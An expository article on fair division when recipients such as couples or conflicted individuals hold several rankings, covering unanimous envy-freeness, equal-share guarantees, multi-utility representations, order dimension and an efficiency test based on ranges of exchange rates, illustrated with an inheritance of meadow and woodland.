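# Fair Division by Unanimous Agreement When Preferences Are Incomplete

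## Fair division when each recipient has several rankings

Fair division is the study of how to split goods among people who have equal claims to them. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus began the modern study in 1948 by proving that several people can divide a cake so that each gets a share they consider fair. Economists and computer scientists have since applied the subject to inheritances, rent and disputed land. The standard theory assumes that each recipient has one ranking of the things they might receive. This assumption works less well for a family, a country or a person with conflicting aims than for a person who knows what they want. The theory for those harder cases is newer and has fewer clear results.

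Three siblings, Ada, Ben and Clara, inherit three hectares of meadow and three of woodland. Ada and Ben are single, but Clara will share her portion with her husband, David. Suppose Ada takes one and a third hectares of meadow and two thirds of a hectare of woodland, Ben takes the reverse, and Clara and David take one hectare of each. Clara cares more about meadow and thinks Ada did best, while David cares more about woodland and thinks Ben did best. Whether the couple's share is fair compared with Ada's or Ben's depends on which spouse is judging, because David would refuse to trade it for Ada's and Clara would refuse to trade it for Ben's.

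*Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2020) starts from an inheritance of this kind. Its other examples include neighbouring countries that divide disputed land, water or oil, where citizens of the same country may value those resources differently, and teams in a company that share office space and computing time. The published version, *Fairness for multi-self agents* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2023), treats a single person with several selves, who may be unable to merge their objectives into one ranking. The mathematics is largely the same. A recipient is whoever gets one bundle, and a part is any component of a recipient that has its own complete ranking. All the parts of a recipient share the same bundle, so Clara can't keep the meadow for herself. Shares are also set per recipient, not per person, so the couple's claim is no larger than Ada's.

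### Efficiency and three tests of fairness

A bundle lists an amount of each good. An allocation gives each recipient one bundle without using more of any good than there is. The equal share is the bundle each recipient would get if every good were split evenly, here one hectare of meadow and one of woodland.

Suppose Ada and Clara score a bundle of *m* hectares of meadow and *w* hectares of woodland at *m*²*w*, while Ben and David score it at *mw*². The scores only rank bundles, so a bundle that scores 1.2 is not "twice as good" as one that scores 0.6. For now, let Clara and David settle their differences by multiplying their two scores, which ranks bundles in the same order as *m* × *w*.

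| Bundle | Meadow | Woodland | Ada and Clara (*m*²*w*) | Ben and David (*mw*²) | The couple jointly (*mw*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Ben's | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| The couple's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An allocation is Pareto optimal, or efficient, when no feasible change would benefit someone and harm nobody. An even split of the estate is not efficient. Starting from one hectare of each, Ada can give Ben a third of a hectare of woodland in return for a third of a hectare of meadow. Both their scores rise from 1 to 1.19, and Clara and David keep what they had. When there is more than one good, an even split is usually inefficient, so economists have looked for other tests of fairness that an efficient allocation can pass. Three have become standard.

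The simplest fairness test is the equal-share guarantee, which holds when every recipient likes their own bundle at least as much as the equal share. The allocation in the table passes because Ada and Ben score their bundles above 1 and the couple hold the equal share itself. If Ada instead received two hectares of meadow and no woodland, the guarantee would fail, because she would score that bundle at zero even though she would have as much land as before.

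An allocation is envy-free when nobody prefers another recipient's bundle to their own. This test is usually credited to the economist Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967, but Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) traces the idea to a few pages that Jan Tinbergen wrote in 1953 after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. "Envy" here refers only to a comparison between bundles, so Ada can envy Ben while being delighted for him. In the table, nobody envies anybody as long as the couple rank bundles jointly. They then score their own bundle at 1 and each sibling's at 0.89.

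Neither envy-freeness nor the equal-share guarantee implies the other. Suppose Ben gets only 0.63 hectares of meadow and 1.26 of woodland, Ada gets 1.37 and 0.74, and the couple keep one hectare of each. Everybody still does at least as well as the equal share, though Ben only barely does. But the couple score Ada's bundle at 1.014, so they envy her. An allocation can also be envy-free without meeting the equal-share guarantee. If Ada and Ben alone divide two hectares of each good, and Ada gets 1.8 of meadow and 0.3 of woodland while Ben gets the remaining 0.2 and 1.7, neither envies the other, but both would rather have the equal share. That allocation is inefficient, but Thomson shows that even some efficient envy-free allocations leave a recipient below the equal share.

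The third test is egalitarian equivalence, which Pazner and Schmeidler (1978) introduced in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*. An allocation passes if every recipient is indifferent between the bundle they hold and a single reference bundle, the same for everyone. For example, suppose Ada gets about 1.308 hectares of meadow and 0.654 of woodland, Ben gets the reverse, and the couple get 1.038 of each. Ada and Ben each find their own bundle exactly as good as the couple's, so all three recipients are as well off, in their own judgment, as if they had received identical bundles. Some critics objected to the test because the reference bundle couldn't actually be given to all three, which would take more than 3.1 hectares of each good. Thomson doesn't find the objection very persuasive, since theorists in several neighbouring fields also judge actual outcomes against hypothetical ones.

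### Foley's argument from equal endowments

Efficiency, envy-freeness and the equal-share guarantee can all hold at once when each recipient has one complete ranking. The proof, which Bade and Segal-Halevi credit to Foley, uses a market.

Each recipient starts with the equal share and can trade it at prices that are the same for everyone. A market equilibrium from equal endowments is a set of prices and an allocation such that each recipient gets the best bundle they can afford and the amounts they want add up to what exists. In the siblings' case, both kinds of land have the same equilibrium price. If a hectare of either costs 1, each recipient has 2 to spend. Ada spends two thirds of her money on meadow, Ben spends two thirds of his on woodland, and the couple, who rank jointly, split theirs evenly. The result is the allocation in the table.

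Such an equilibrium gives everyone at least the equal share, because each recipient started with the equal share and could have kept it. It is also envy-free. Everyone faces the same prices and has the same amount to spend, so Ada could have bought Ben's bundle and would have done so if she had preferred it.

The equilibrium allocation is also efficient. Suppose another allocation made one recipient better off and nobody worse off. The recipient who gains must be getting a bundle that costs more than 2, since otherwise they would have bought it already. Each of the others must be getting a bundle that costs at least 2, since otherwise they could have bought it and used the leftover money to get something slightly better than their equilibrium bundle. The three bundles together therefore cost more than 6. But all the land costs exactly 6 at these prices, so the siblings don't have enough land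 for this allocation.

The argument requires an equilibrium to exist. The usual assumptions for this are that recipients want more of the goods and that their preferences are convex, meaning roughly that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse one. Thomson notes that weaker conditions are enough, but without convexity there are cases where no efficient allocation is envy-free. The same can happen when the recipients also produce the goods and some are more productive than others.

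Pazner and Schmeidler showed that efficient egalitarian-equivalent allocations exist without any convexity assumption, provided recipients strictly prefer more of each good, and that they also exist in economies with production. One way to find such an allocation is to start with the equal share as the reference bundle and scale it up gradually, checking at each size whether the available goods could give every recipient something at least as good. At the largest size at which this is possible, every recipient must be indifferent between their own share and the reference bundle. If someone preferred their own share, one could take a little from them, spread it among the others and scale the reference bundle up further. The same argument shows that the allocation is efficient. For the siblings, the process stops at 1.038 hectares of each.

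The two approaches also divide the gains differently. In the market, Ada and Ben gain by trading with each other, while the couple have no reason to trade and get only their equal share. Under egalitarian equivalence with this reference bundle, all three end up with the equivalent of a 3.8 per cent larger equal share. The market allocation isn't egalitarian-equivalent for any reference bundle, because a bundle that matched both Ada's and Ben's scores of 1.19 would have to hold about 1.06 hectares of each kind of land, and the couple would strictly prefer that to their equal share.

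Egalitarian equivalence has its own weakness, since it can allow a lot of envy. Thomson notes that an efficient, egalitarian-equivalent allocation may even give the whole estate to one recipient. A reference bundle proportional to the total endowment prevents this because it secures the equal share for everyone, but envy can remain with three or more recipients. In some economies, every efficient, egalitarian-equivalent allocation leaves somebody envious.

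### What it means for a couple to agree

The analysis so far treated Clara and David as one person with one ranking. Individually, Clara scores Ada's bundle at 1.19 and her own at 1, so she envies Ada. David envies Ben in the same way. Multiplying their scores made the household look envy-free.

An allocation is unanimously fair by some test when it passes that test according to every part of every recipient. The 2023 article uses the term "unambiguously fair" for this. The market allocation gives every part at least the equal share, so it unanimously passes the equal-share test, but it violates unanimous envy-freeness twice.

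The most cautious way to define a couple's preference without inventing a joint score is to count only what they agree on. A recipient unanimously prefers one bundle to another when at least one part of the recipient prefers the first and no part prefers the second. Bade and Segal-Halevi illustrate this with a husband and wife, writing each bundle as a pair of utilities, his first and hers second. The couple unanimously prefer a bundle that gives (9, 1) to one that gives (3, 1), because he prefers it and she is indifferent. If one bundle gives (1, 2) and another gives (4, 1), she prefers the first and he prefers the second, so the two are incomparable. A preference that leaves some bundles unranked in this way is called incomplete.

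Calling two bundles unranked is different from calling them equally good. In Bade and Segal-Halevi's example, adding the square root of the husband's utility to the wife's utility gives 3 for both bundles, but this tie depends on the formula and the units. Doubling all of the husband's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged, yet the totals become about 3.41 and 3.83, so the second bundle wins. The unanimous verdict stays the same because it uses only each spouse's ranking of the bundles. This fits a general result in their paper, that a recipient's parts (here, the two spouses) agree on a comparison exactly when every reasonable way of combining their rankings gives the same verdict. When the parts disagree, some way of combining their rankings places the first bundle higher and another places the second higher.

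A couple is indifferent between two bundles only when both spouses are, and a small improvement shows how this differs from incomparability. Suppose the first bundle is improved from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.1), which both spouses prefer. If the couple had been indifferent between (1, 2) and (4, 1), they would now prefer the improved bundle to (4, 1). But the husband still prefers (4, 1) and the wife still prefers the other bundle. Unlike indifference, incomparability is also not transitive, because (4, 1) is incomparable with both (1, 2) and (1.1, 2.1), yet the couple prefer (1.1, 2.1) to (1, 2).

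With a complete ranking, "I like my bundle at least as much as yours" and "I don't prefer your bundle to mine" are equivalent, but they give different answers for Clara and David. The household fails the first test because Clara doesn't think their bundle is at least as good as Ada's. It passes the second because David would hate Ada's bundle, so the two don't unanimously prefer it. The household therefore envies Ada under the first test but not under the second. The unanimous test uses the first, which is more demanding.

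### Why more parts help efficiency and hurt fairness

When each recipient has several parts, an allocation is Pareto optimal if no feasible change benefits some part of some recipient without harming any part of any recipient. Every part can therefore veto both a proposed improvement and a claim that an allocation is fair. Adding parts to an economy thus tends to make more allocations Pareto optimal and fewer fair, and a smaller version of the inheritance example shows both effects.

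Suppose only Ada and Ben divide two hectares of meadow and two of woodland. While they are single, an equal split is inefficient because both would gain by trading a third of a hectare of meadow for a third of a hectare of woodland. Now suppose each marries someone with the opposite taste, so each household has one person who scores a bundle of *m* hectares of meadow and *w* of woodland at *m*²*w* and one who scores it at *mw*². The same trade would lower the scores of Ada's husband and Ben's wife from 1 to 0.59, so both would object.

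No other trade does better. If both spouses in a household score their bundle at 1 or more, the product of their scores, and therefore *m* × *w*, is at least 1. Two amounts whose product is at least 1 must add up to at least 2, and they add up to exactly 2 only when both equal 1. Each household would therefore need at least two of the four available hectares, so only the equal split keeps all four people at 1 or above. The two marriages have made the equal split efficient, although the same division of land was inefficient before them.

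The same marriages shrink the set of fair allocations. As singles, Ada and Ben have many envy-free allocations, including the equal split and the one they reach by trading. After the marriages, each household contains one person who scores bundles at *m*²*w* and one who scores them at *mw*². The two people who use *m*²*w* have identical tastes, so neither envies the other's household only if they score the two bundles equally. The same is true of the two who use *mw*². If each household gets some of both goods, both equalities hold only when the bundles are identical, so the equal split is the only envy-free allocation left.

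The effect on fairness always holds, because a new part can add a complaint but can't remove an existing one. The effect on efficiency can fail if the new part strictly prefers a change to which all the others were indifferent, since an efficient allocation then becomes inefficient. Strictly convex preferences rule this out. If all the existing parts were indifferent between the old and new bundles, a half-and-half mixture would have been strictly better for the existing parts of any recipient whose bundle changes, so the old allocation would already have been inefficient.

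In the example with two couples, the equal split is both efficient and unanimously envy-free, so disagreements within the couples do not prevent a fair allocation. The equal split always satisfies the unanimous equal-share guarantee, but Bade and Segal-Halevi show that with three or more recipients, some economies have no allocation that is both efficient and unanimously envy-free.

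## Writing down the parts and what each one prefers

Clara and David are easy to list as two parts because each can say which of two bundles they prefer. Listing the parts is harder when the recipient is one person torn between two aims, or a company weighing cost against safety. Often the only evidence is a record of choices, some of them unsettled. To apply the unanimous tests, an analyst has to find a list of parts, each with a complete ranking, whose agreements and disagreements reproduce that record.

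This is possible whenever the record is transitive, meaning that a recipient who ranks *x* at least as high as *y* and *y* at least as high as *z* also ranks *x* at least as high as *z*. Mathematicians call such a relation a preorder, provided every option also counts as at least as good as itself. The list of parts is then a set *U* of utility functions such that

*x* ≽ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every *u* in *U*,

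where *x* ≽ *y* means that the recipient ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Every preorder has one, a result that *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits to Evren and Ok, and any relation that has one must be a preorder.

For each option *z*, the proof creates a part that scores an option 1 if the recipient ranks it at least as high as *z*, and 0 otherwise. If the recipient ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, then by transitivity every part that scores *y* at 1 also scores *x* at 1, so no part objects. If the recipient doesn't rank *x* at least as high as *y*, the part created for *y* scores *y* at 1 and *x* at 0, so it objects. This method needs as many parts as there are options, and nobody would recognise these pass-or-fail parts as their own aims. A much shorter list is usually enough.

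### How many parts a record requires

Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller proved in 1941 that any partial order (a preorder without ties) consists of the comparisons on which a set of complete rankings without ties all agree. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) defines the order dimension as the smallest number of rankings needed.

Suppose Clara and David can choose among four plots of equal size. One is bare, one has an orchard, one has a stream and one has both. The couple would swap the bare plot for any of the others, and the orchard plot or the stream plot for the plot with both. But they wouldn't swap the orchard plot for the stream plot, or vice versa. Assume for now that this is a real disagreement and not a tie.

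One complete ranking can't reproduce these choices, because it would have to put the orchard plot above the stream plot, below it or level with it. Two rankings can, so the order dimension is two. The table gives two pairs of rankings that work, where higher numbers mean better plots.

| Plot | Clara | David | Cares only about orchards | Cares only about streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
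| Orchard | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stream | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Clara and David each value both features and disagree only about which matters more, while each member of the other pair cares about only one feature. An analyst can't tell from the choices alone which pair is the right one. This ambiguity doesn't affect efficiency or the unanimous fairness tests, because those depend only on which bundles the recipient unanimously prefers.

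With a barn as a third feature, there are six plots that have either one or two of the three features. Suppose the couple accept any swap that keeps the features they have and adds another, and refuse all others. They would give up the plot with only an orchard for one with an orchard and a stream, but not for one with a stream and a barn. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) analyses a six-option order with this structure, which needs three utility functions.

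Two parts are too few to explain the three refusals. One part must prefer an orchard alone to a stream and a barn, one must prefer a stream alone to an orchard and a barn, and one must prefer a barn alone to an orchard and a stream. No single part can hold two of these views. If Clara held the first two, she would prefer the orchard to the stream and barn together, and therefore to the stream alone, since she finds the stream and barn at least as good as the stream alone. By the same reasoning, she would prefer the stream to the orchard, which contradicts the first preference. Three parts are enough if one puts every plot with an orchard above every plot without one, and the other two do the same for streams and barns. Since Clara and David are only two people, choices like these would mean that one of them has more than one ranking or that somebody else has a say.

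An analyst who offered the couple only the first four plots would have found two parts and missed the third. A subset of the options never has a higher order dimension than the full set, a property that *Reverse mathematics and dimension of posets* (2026) calls monotonicity. Testing more options can therefore reveal more parts but can't reduce the number required.

The order dimension also has an upper limit, which is the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable options. Robert Dilworth observed this in a footnote in 1950, according to *Comparing Dushnik-Miller Dimension, Boolean Dimension and Local Dimension* (2017). For the six plots, the limit is three, which equals the order dimension. In other cases the limit is far too high. For example, twenty mutually incomparable options need only two parts, which rank them in opposite orders.

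Computing the smallest number of parts exactly is hard. Every refused swap needs a part that objects to it, and the analyst has to sort these objections into as few groups as possible so that one part can hold all the objections in a group without its preferences forming a cycle. This resembles colouring a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points match. Efficient algorithms can check whether two parts are enough. For three or any larger fixed number, Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the question is NP-complete, as *On hybrid order dimension* (2020) recounts, so no known method is fast on all large cases. *The Hardness of Approximating the Threshold Dimension, Boxicity and Cubicity* (2009) cites a proof that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the smallest number to within a factor of roughly the square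 root of the number of options.

In practice an analyst often knows the parts already. A family of four has four parts even if two rankings would reproduce all of its joint choices. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that an engineer knows in advance the number of criteria, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car.

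Divisible goods add a complication because they allow infinitely many bundles. Candeal describes an infinite version of the six-plot pattern in which every low option has one high option it can't be compared with, and no finite list of parts can represent it. More generally, Evren and Ok (2011) find in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that such representations exist under surprisingly weak conditions, except when the list has to be finite. Even a complete ranking may have no utility function. For example, someone who always wants more meadow, and considers woodland only to break ties, can rank any two bundles, but no assignment of numbers to bundles reproduces that ranking. Bade and Segal-Halevi avoid both problems by assuming a finite number of individuals, each with a continuous utility function.

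### Choices between lotteries

Rankings of certain outcomes carry no information about how a part would trade off risks. If the siblings might draw lots for a plot, the analyst needs to know how each part ranks lotteries too. A lottery *p* gives each outcome *z* a probability *p*(*z*), and a part with utility function *u* values it at the expected utility E*ₚ*[*u*], the sum of *p*(*z*)*u*(*z*) over all outcomes. The recipient's preference then has the form

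*p* ≽ *q* exactly when E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*q*[*u*] for every *u* in *U*.

Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without complete preferences in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a representation theorem of this form in 2004. The theorem requires preferences to form a preorder and satisfy independence and continuity. Independence means that if a recipient prefers *p* to *q*, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change the preference. Continuity means roughly that a preference that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, settled a question the 2004 paper had left open by showing that, for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, the theorem holds whenever the set of outcomes is finite or can be listed one by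 one. Under the same continuity condition, it can fail for larger sets.

The lotteries add information that rankings of the plots leave out. Suppose Clara values a meadow plot at 1, a mixed plot at 0.6 and a woodland plot at 0, and David values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. The couple disagree about every pair of plots, but both prefer the mixed plot to a coin toss between meadow and woodland, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If both valued the mixed plot at 0.4 instead, they would rank the three plots as before, but both would prefer the coin toss.

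Leonetti also shows how far such choices determine the utility functions. Multiplying all of a part's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the choices. Choices between lotteries can therefore show how strongly Clara feels about one difference compared with another, but not how strongly she feels compared with David. Adding a part whose utilities are an average of those of existing parts doesn't change the choices either. For example, an adviser who averaged Clara's and David's utilities would never object to something they both accepted.

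### Where parts come from

An analyst can ask each member of a family separately what they prefer, but has to identify the parts of a single person some other way, and economists have proposed several.

One source of parts is the way a choice is presented. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein (2008) use the term "frames" for details such as the order in which a seller lists the options or which option applies by default. If Clara ranks plots one way when she sees a map and another way when she walks the land, Bade and Segal-Halevi suggest treating each ranking as a part. The same approach works for rankings that change over time. Somebody who plans to save but spends when payday arrives has one ranking in advance and another on the day. Some frames may not deserve a veto, however, because giving one to a ranking based on a misprinted map would protect a mistake.

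Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) judge a person's welfare directly from their choices. They count one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is also available. This gives an incomplete ranking without requiring a theory of why the choices conflict, but the ranking may not be transitive. Suppose Clara picks the orchard over the stream, the stream over the barn and the barn over the orchard, and picks the orchard when all three are on offer. She never picks the stream when she could have the orchard, or the barn when she could have the stream, so the orchard is unambiguously better than the stream, and the stream than the barn. But the orchard and the barn are unranked, because she has picked each when the other was available.

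No list of parts can reproduce that pattern, because parts that all ranked the orchard above the stream and the stream above the barn would also rank the orchard above the barn. The analyst could add the missing comparison, but that would overrule a choice Clara made. The analyst could instead look for the conditions under which her choices are consistent and treat each set of conditions as a part. That preserves more of her choices but requires explaining how the parts differ.

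A third source is uncertainty about probabilities. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person has one utility function but several probability estimates, and prefers a change only if it raises expected utility under every estimate. Suppose a plot will be worth 3 to Ben if the council builds a road and 1 if it doesn't, and he thinks the chance of a road is between 30 and 60 per cent. The plot's expected value is then between 1.6 and 2.2. If his present plot is certain to be worth 1.8, the two are incomparable. Bewley also assumes that people in this position keep what they have.

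Ben's case differs from that of a couple who agree on the chances but want different things. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call Ben's kind of incompleteness indecisiveness in beliefs and the couple's kind indecisiveness in tastes. New information can remove indecisiveness in beliefs and so shorten the list of parts. Once the council announces its decision, Ben's estimates coincide and his extra parts disappear, but an announcement about the road won't settle whether orchards are better than streams. Both kinds can occur together, as in the model in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019). A couple with two sets of tastes and three probability estimates could have as many as six parts.

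### Telling incomparability from indifference

All of this assumes that the analyst can recognise an incomparable pair. If Clara and David refuse to swap the orchard plot for the stream plot in either direction, they may disagree or they may both be indifferent. Asking them to choose a plot doesn't show which is true, since people who are indifferent and people who can't decide may both pick at random.

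Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok (2006) proposed distinguishing indifference from incomparability by looking at how the two options compare with other options. Two options that a recipient finds equally good should be interchangeable in every other choice, while two incomparable options needn't be. A practical version is to improve one option slightly, in a way that every part values, and ask again. A small improvement breaks a tie but usually doesn't resolve a disagreement between parts. Drago and colleagues follow Eliaz and Ok in treating indifference and incomparability as separate answers.

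In the inheritance example, Clara prefers Ada's bundle to the equal share and David prefers the equal share. Clara would keep her preference until Ada's bundle had shrunk by about 5.5 per cent in both meadow and woodland, and David would keep his until it had grown by about 19 per cent. Between those two sizes the couple can't rank the bundle against the equal share, so enlarging it by 10 per cent wouldn't settle their choice. If Clara were choosing alone, she would be indifferent at only one size, and any increase from there would settle her choice.

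An improvement that is too large can settle a real disagreement and make it look like a tie. People may not notice one that is too small, which makes a tie look like a disagreement. Repeating the test with several sizes, and with improvements to each option in turn, reduces both risks.

A test can also fail for reasons other than conflicting parts. Drago and colleagues distinguish conflict between objectives from incomplete data, ambiguous questions and irrationality in the person answering. If Clara has never visited the stream, she may be unable to compare it with the orchard even after someone improves the orchard. Status quo bias can also make someone refuse a slightly better plot because they already own another. The analyst can check for this by offering both plots to someone who owns neither, which removes an owner's reluctance to swap but leaves any conflict between two aims.

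### Whether the parts are real

The same mathematics entered AI alignment research in 2019, in an argument about whether a rational agent must have a single utility function. The usual argument that it must is that an agent without one can lose money. Someone who prefers an orchard to a stream, a stream to a barn and a barn to an orchard might pay a little for each swap and end up where they started. But an agent that refuses to swap the orchard for the stream, or the stream for the orchard, doesn't lose money this way, because its preferences are incomplete but not circular.

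Such an agent can be modelled as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over every change. For any consistent preferences over a finite set of options, the smallest number of subagents needed is the order dimension of those preferences. An agent's history can also affect its choices. If Clara and David start with the bare plot and are offered the orchard first, they will take it and later refuse the stream, but if the offers come in the other order, they will end up with the stream. Financial markets are another example of such a committee. A market generally has no single utility function, because its response to an offer depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, but each trader accepts only deals that don't leave them worse off. On this argument, human behaviour may also be close to that of a committee, in line with psychological theories that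 describe the mind as several competing parts.

Critics object that this last step doesn't follow. A person may leave two options unranked because they lack information or the time to work out an answer, and a committee could reproduce their choices in either case. The four plots show the same problem, since two different committees fit identical choices. One reply is that the model is only meant to describe behaviour, much as economists describe a shopper with a utility function without claiming that the shopper calculates one. On that reading the mathematics is sound, but it can't be evidence that the mind contains separate agents. Some of the argument's supporters have also changed their minds about whether a committee would keep using its vetoes, since its members could gain by making deals.

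For fair division, the objection matters more for some recipients than for others. David has his own interests, so overruling him wrongs somebody. But if an analyst infers two parts from one person's choices, and a different pair would fit those choices equally well, it's harder to say that either part has a claim of its own. The unanimous tests avoid this difficulty because they give the same verdicts for both pairs, whereas the answer from a method that balances the parts against one another can depend on which pair the analyst wrote down.

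### Errors in the list

The most damaging error is to leave out a part. Suppose the couple and Ben each hold the equal share, and the analyst lists only Clara, omitting David. If the couple then made the same trade with Ben that Ada made in the market, it would look like an improvement that harms nobody, but David would be worse off. The omission would also hide David's envy of Ben in the market allocation. If a recipient refuses a swap that every listed part would accept, a part may be missing.

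Listing the same part twice doesn't affect the unanimous tests, because a second identical objection changes nothing, but it can matter when an analyst balances parts against one another. Leximin, a common method, compares two options by the score of the worst-off part and, if those scores are equal, by the score of the second worst-off. Suppose a company scores one office at 1 for safety and 3 for cost, and another at 2 for safety and 1 for cost. The lowest scores are equal, and the second-lowest are 3 and 2, so leximin picks the first office. If someone also lists "risk" as a criterion and gives it the same scores as safety, the first office has scores of 1, 1 and 3, and the second has 1, 2 and 2. Leximin now picks the second office, although nobody's opinion of either office has changed.

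Even when the list of parts is right, the choice of utility scales can change which bundle leximin picks. Bade and Segal-Halevi set every part's utility for the equal share to the same number before they compare the worst-off parts, but this fixes only one point on each scale. Suppose one bundle scores 1.10 for Clara and 1.30 for David, another scores 1.25 for Clara and 1.15 for David, and the equal share scores 1 for both. The lowest scores are 1.10 and 1.15, so leximin picks the second bundle. Taking the cube root of all David's scores keeps his ranking the same and the equal share at 1. But his scores for the two bundles fall to about 1.09 and 1.05. These are now the lowest scores, so leximin picks the first bundle. Asking David about lotteries would rule out the cube root, because the new scores would imply a different attitude to risk. It would not rule out multiplying all his gains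 and losses relative to the equal share by the same positive factor, which can also change which spouse counts as worse off.

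## Finding efficient allocations that give every part its equal share

After listing the parts, the analyst looks for an efficient allocation that leaves every part at least as well off as the equal share would. Such an allocation always exists when the goods are divisible and the parts have continuous utility functions. With two goods, there is also a simple way to check whether an allocation is efficient.

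The check uses the exchange rates at which each recipient would trade woodland and meadow. A part's marginal rate of substitution is the number of hectares of woodland they would give up per hectare of meadow, for a small gain in meadow. With one hectare of woodland and one of meadow, Clara's rate is 2 and David's is 0.5. Both would agree to trade a little woodland for meadow only at an exchange rate below 0.5, and to trade a little meadow for woodland only at one above 2. At any exchange rate in between, David objects to trading woodland for meadow and Clara objects to the reverse, so the couple don't trade. Their range of rates runs from 0.5 to 2.

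### The range test

Suppose every recipient holds some of both goods, and every part wants more of both and has a differentiable utility function and strictly convex preferences. The allocation is then Pareto optimal exactly when all the recipients' ranges have at least one point in common:

⋂ [min MRS*ᵢ*, max MRS*ᵢ*] ≠ ∅.

Here MRS*ᵢ* is the marginal rate of substitution of part *i* at the bundle that part's recipient holds. The minimum and maximum are over the parts of one recipient, and the intersection is over all recipients. In the siblings' market allocation, Ada's and Ben's rates are both 1 and the couple's range is 0.5 to 2. All three ranges contain 1, so the allocation is efficient.

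Bade and Segal-Halevi use this test throughout their examples. They credit more general versions to Fon and Otani's *Classical welfare theorems with non-transitive and non-complete preferences* (1979) and Mandler's *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (2014). The recipient can also be one person instead of a family. Mandler's 2008 working paper of the same title applies the idea to the well-known pattern of people demanding more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The most a person would pay and the least they would accept are the two ends of their range.

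One direction of the proof uses a trade. If the ranges have no point in common, the range with the lowest upper end lies entirely below the range with the highest lower end. The recipient with the lower range can then sell a little meadow to the recipient with the higher range at a price between the two ranges, and every part of both recipients gains.

For the other direction, suppose the ranges share a rate *p*, but some other allocation benefits one part and harms none. Moving halfway to that allocation would strictly benefit every part of each recipient whose bundle changes, because their preferences are strictly convex. Say the halfway move changes such a recipient's meadow by Δ*m* and their woodland by Δ*w*. A part with rate *r* can gain only if *r*Δ*m* + Δ*w* is positive. This expression is positive at the recipient's lowest and highest rates, so it is also positive at *p*, which lies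 between them. The sum of *p*Δ*m* + Δ*w* over all recipients is therefore positive. But there is no extra land, so neither the changes in meadow nor the changes in woodland can add up to more than zero, which contradicts the positive sum.

### Two couples trade

Eva and Finn inherit two hectares of meadow and two of woodland. Eva is married to Hugo, and Finn is married to Grace. Each of the four scores a bundle at *m*ᵃ*w*¹⁻ᵃ, where a higher *a* means a stronger taste for meadow. The value of *a* is 0.2 for Eva, 0.4 for Hugo, 0.6 for Grace and 0.8 for Finn. Everyone scores the equal share at 1, and each person's marginal rate of substitution is

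MRS = *a*/(1 − *a*) × *w*/*m*.

At the equal split, Eva and Hugo's range is 0.25 to 0.67 and Finn and Grace's is 1.5 to 4. The ranges don't overlap, so the equal split is inefficient, and all four people would accept a small trade at any exchange rate between 0.67 and 1.5. The table shows what happens if Eva and Hugo trade meadow for an equal area of woodland, an exchange rate of 1.

| Hectares swapped | Eva and Hugo's range | Finn and Grace's range | Efficient? | Eva's and Finn's scores | Hugo's and Grace's scores |
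|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 to 0.67 | 1.5 to 4 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 to 0.81 | 1.23 to 3.27 | No | 1.057 | 1.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 to 1 | 1 to 2.67 | Yes | 1.107 | 1.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 to 1.24 | 0.81 to 2.15 | Yes | 1.149 | 1.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.33 | Yes | 1.204 | 0.967 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 to 3.78 | 0.26 to 0.71 | No | 1.202 | 0.849 |

After a swap of 0.2 hectares, Eva and Hugo have 0.8 hectares of meadow and 1.2 of woodland, and Finn and Grace have the reverse. The two ranges now meet at 1, and all four people are better off than at the equal split. Everyone wanted to continue up to this point, but further swapping makes Hugo and Grace worse off, while Eva and Finn keep gaining until the swap reaches 0.6 hectares. Past 0.6, all four would rather trade some of the land back.

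Swaps between 0.2 and 0.6 hectares are therefore efficient, but they don't all meet the equal-share guarantee. Hugo and Grace fall below their equal-share score of 1 once the swap exceeds about 0.39 hectares. A swap of half a hectare, for example, is efficient because any change would hurt somebody, but Hugo and Grace would both prefer an even split of the land.

The couples could also have traded at other prices, so the table leaves out many efficient allocations. If Eva and Finn were single, an allocation that gave both of them some of each good would be efficient only if the ratio of woodland to meadow in Eva's bundle was exactly 16 times the ratio in Finn's. For Hugo and Grace as single people, the figure would be 2.25. For the two couples, any figure from 2.25 to 16 is efficient. The efficient allocations for two single people form a curve, while those for the two couples fill the area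 between two such curves, so efficiency alone does little to narrow the couples' choice.

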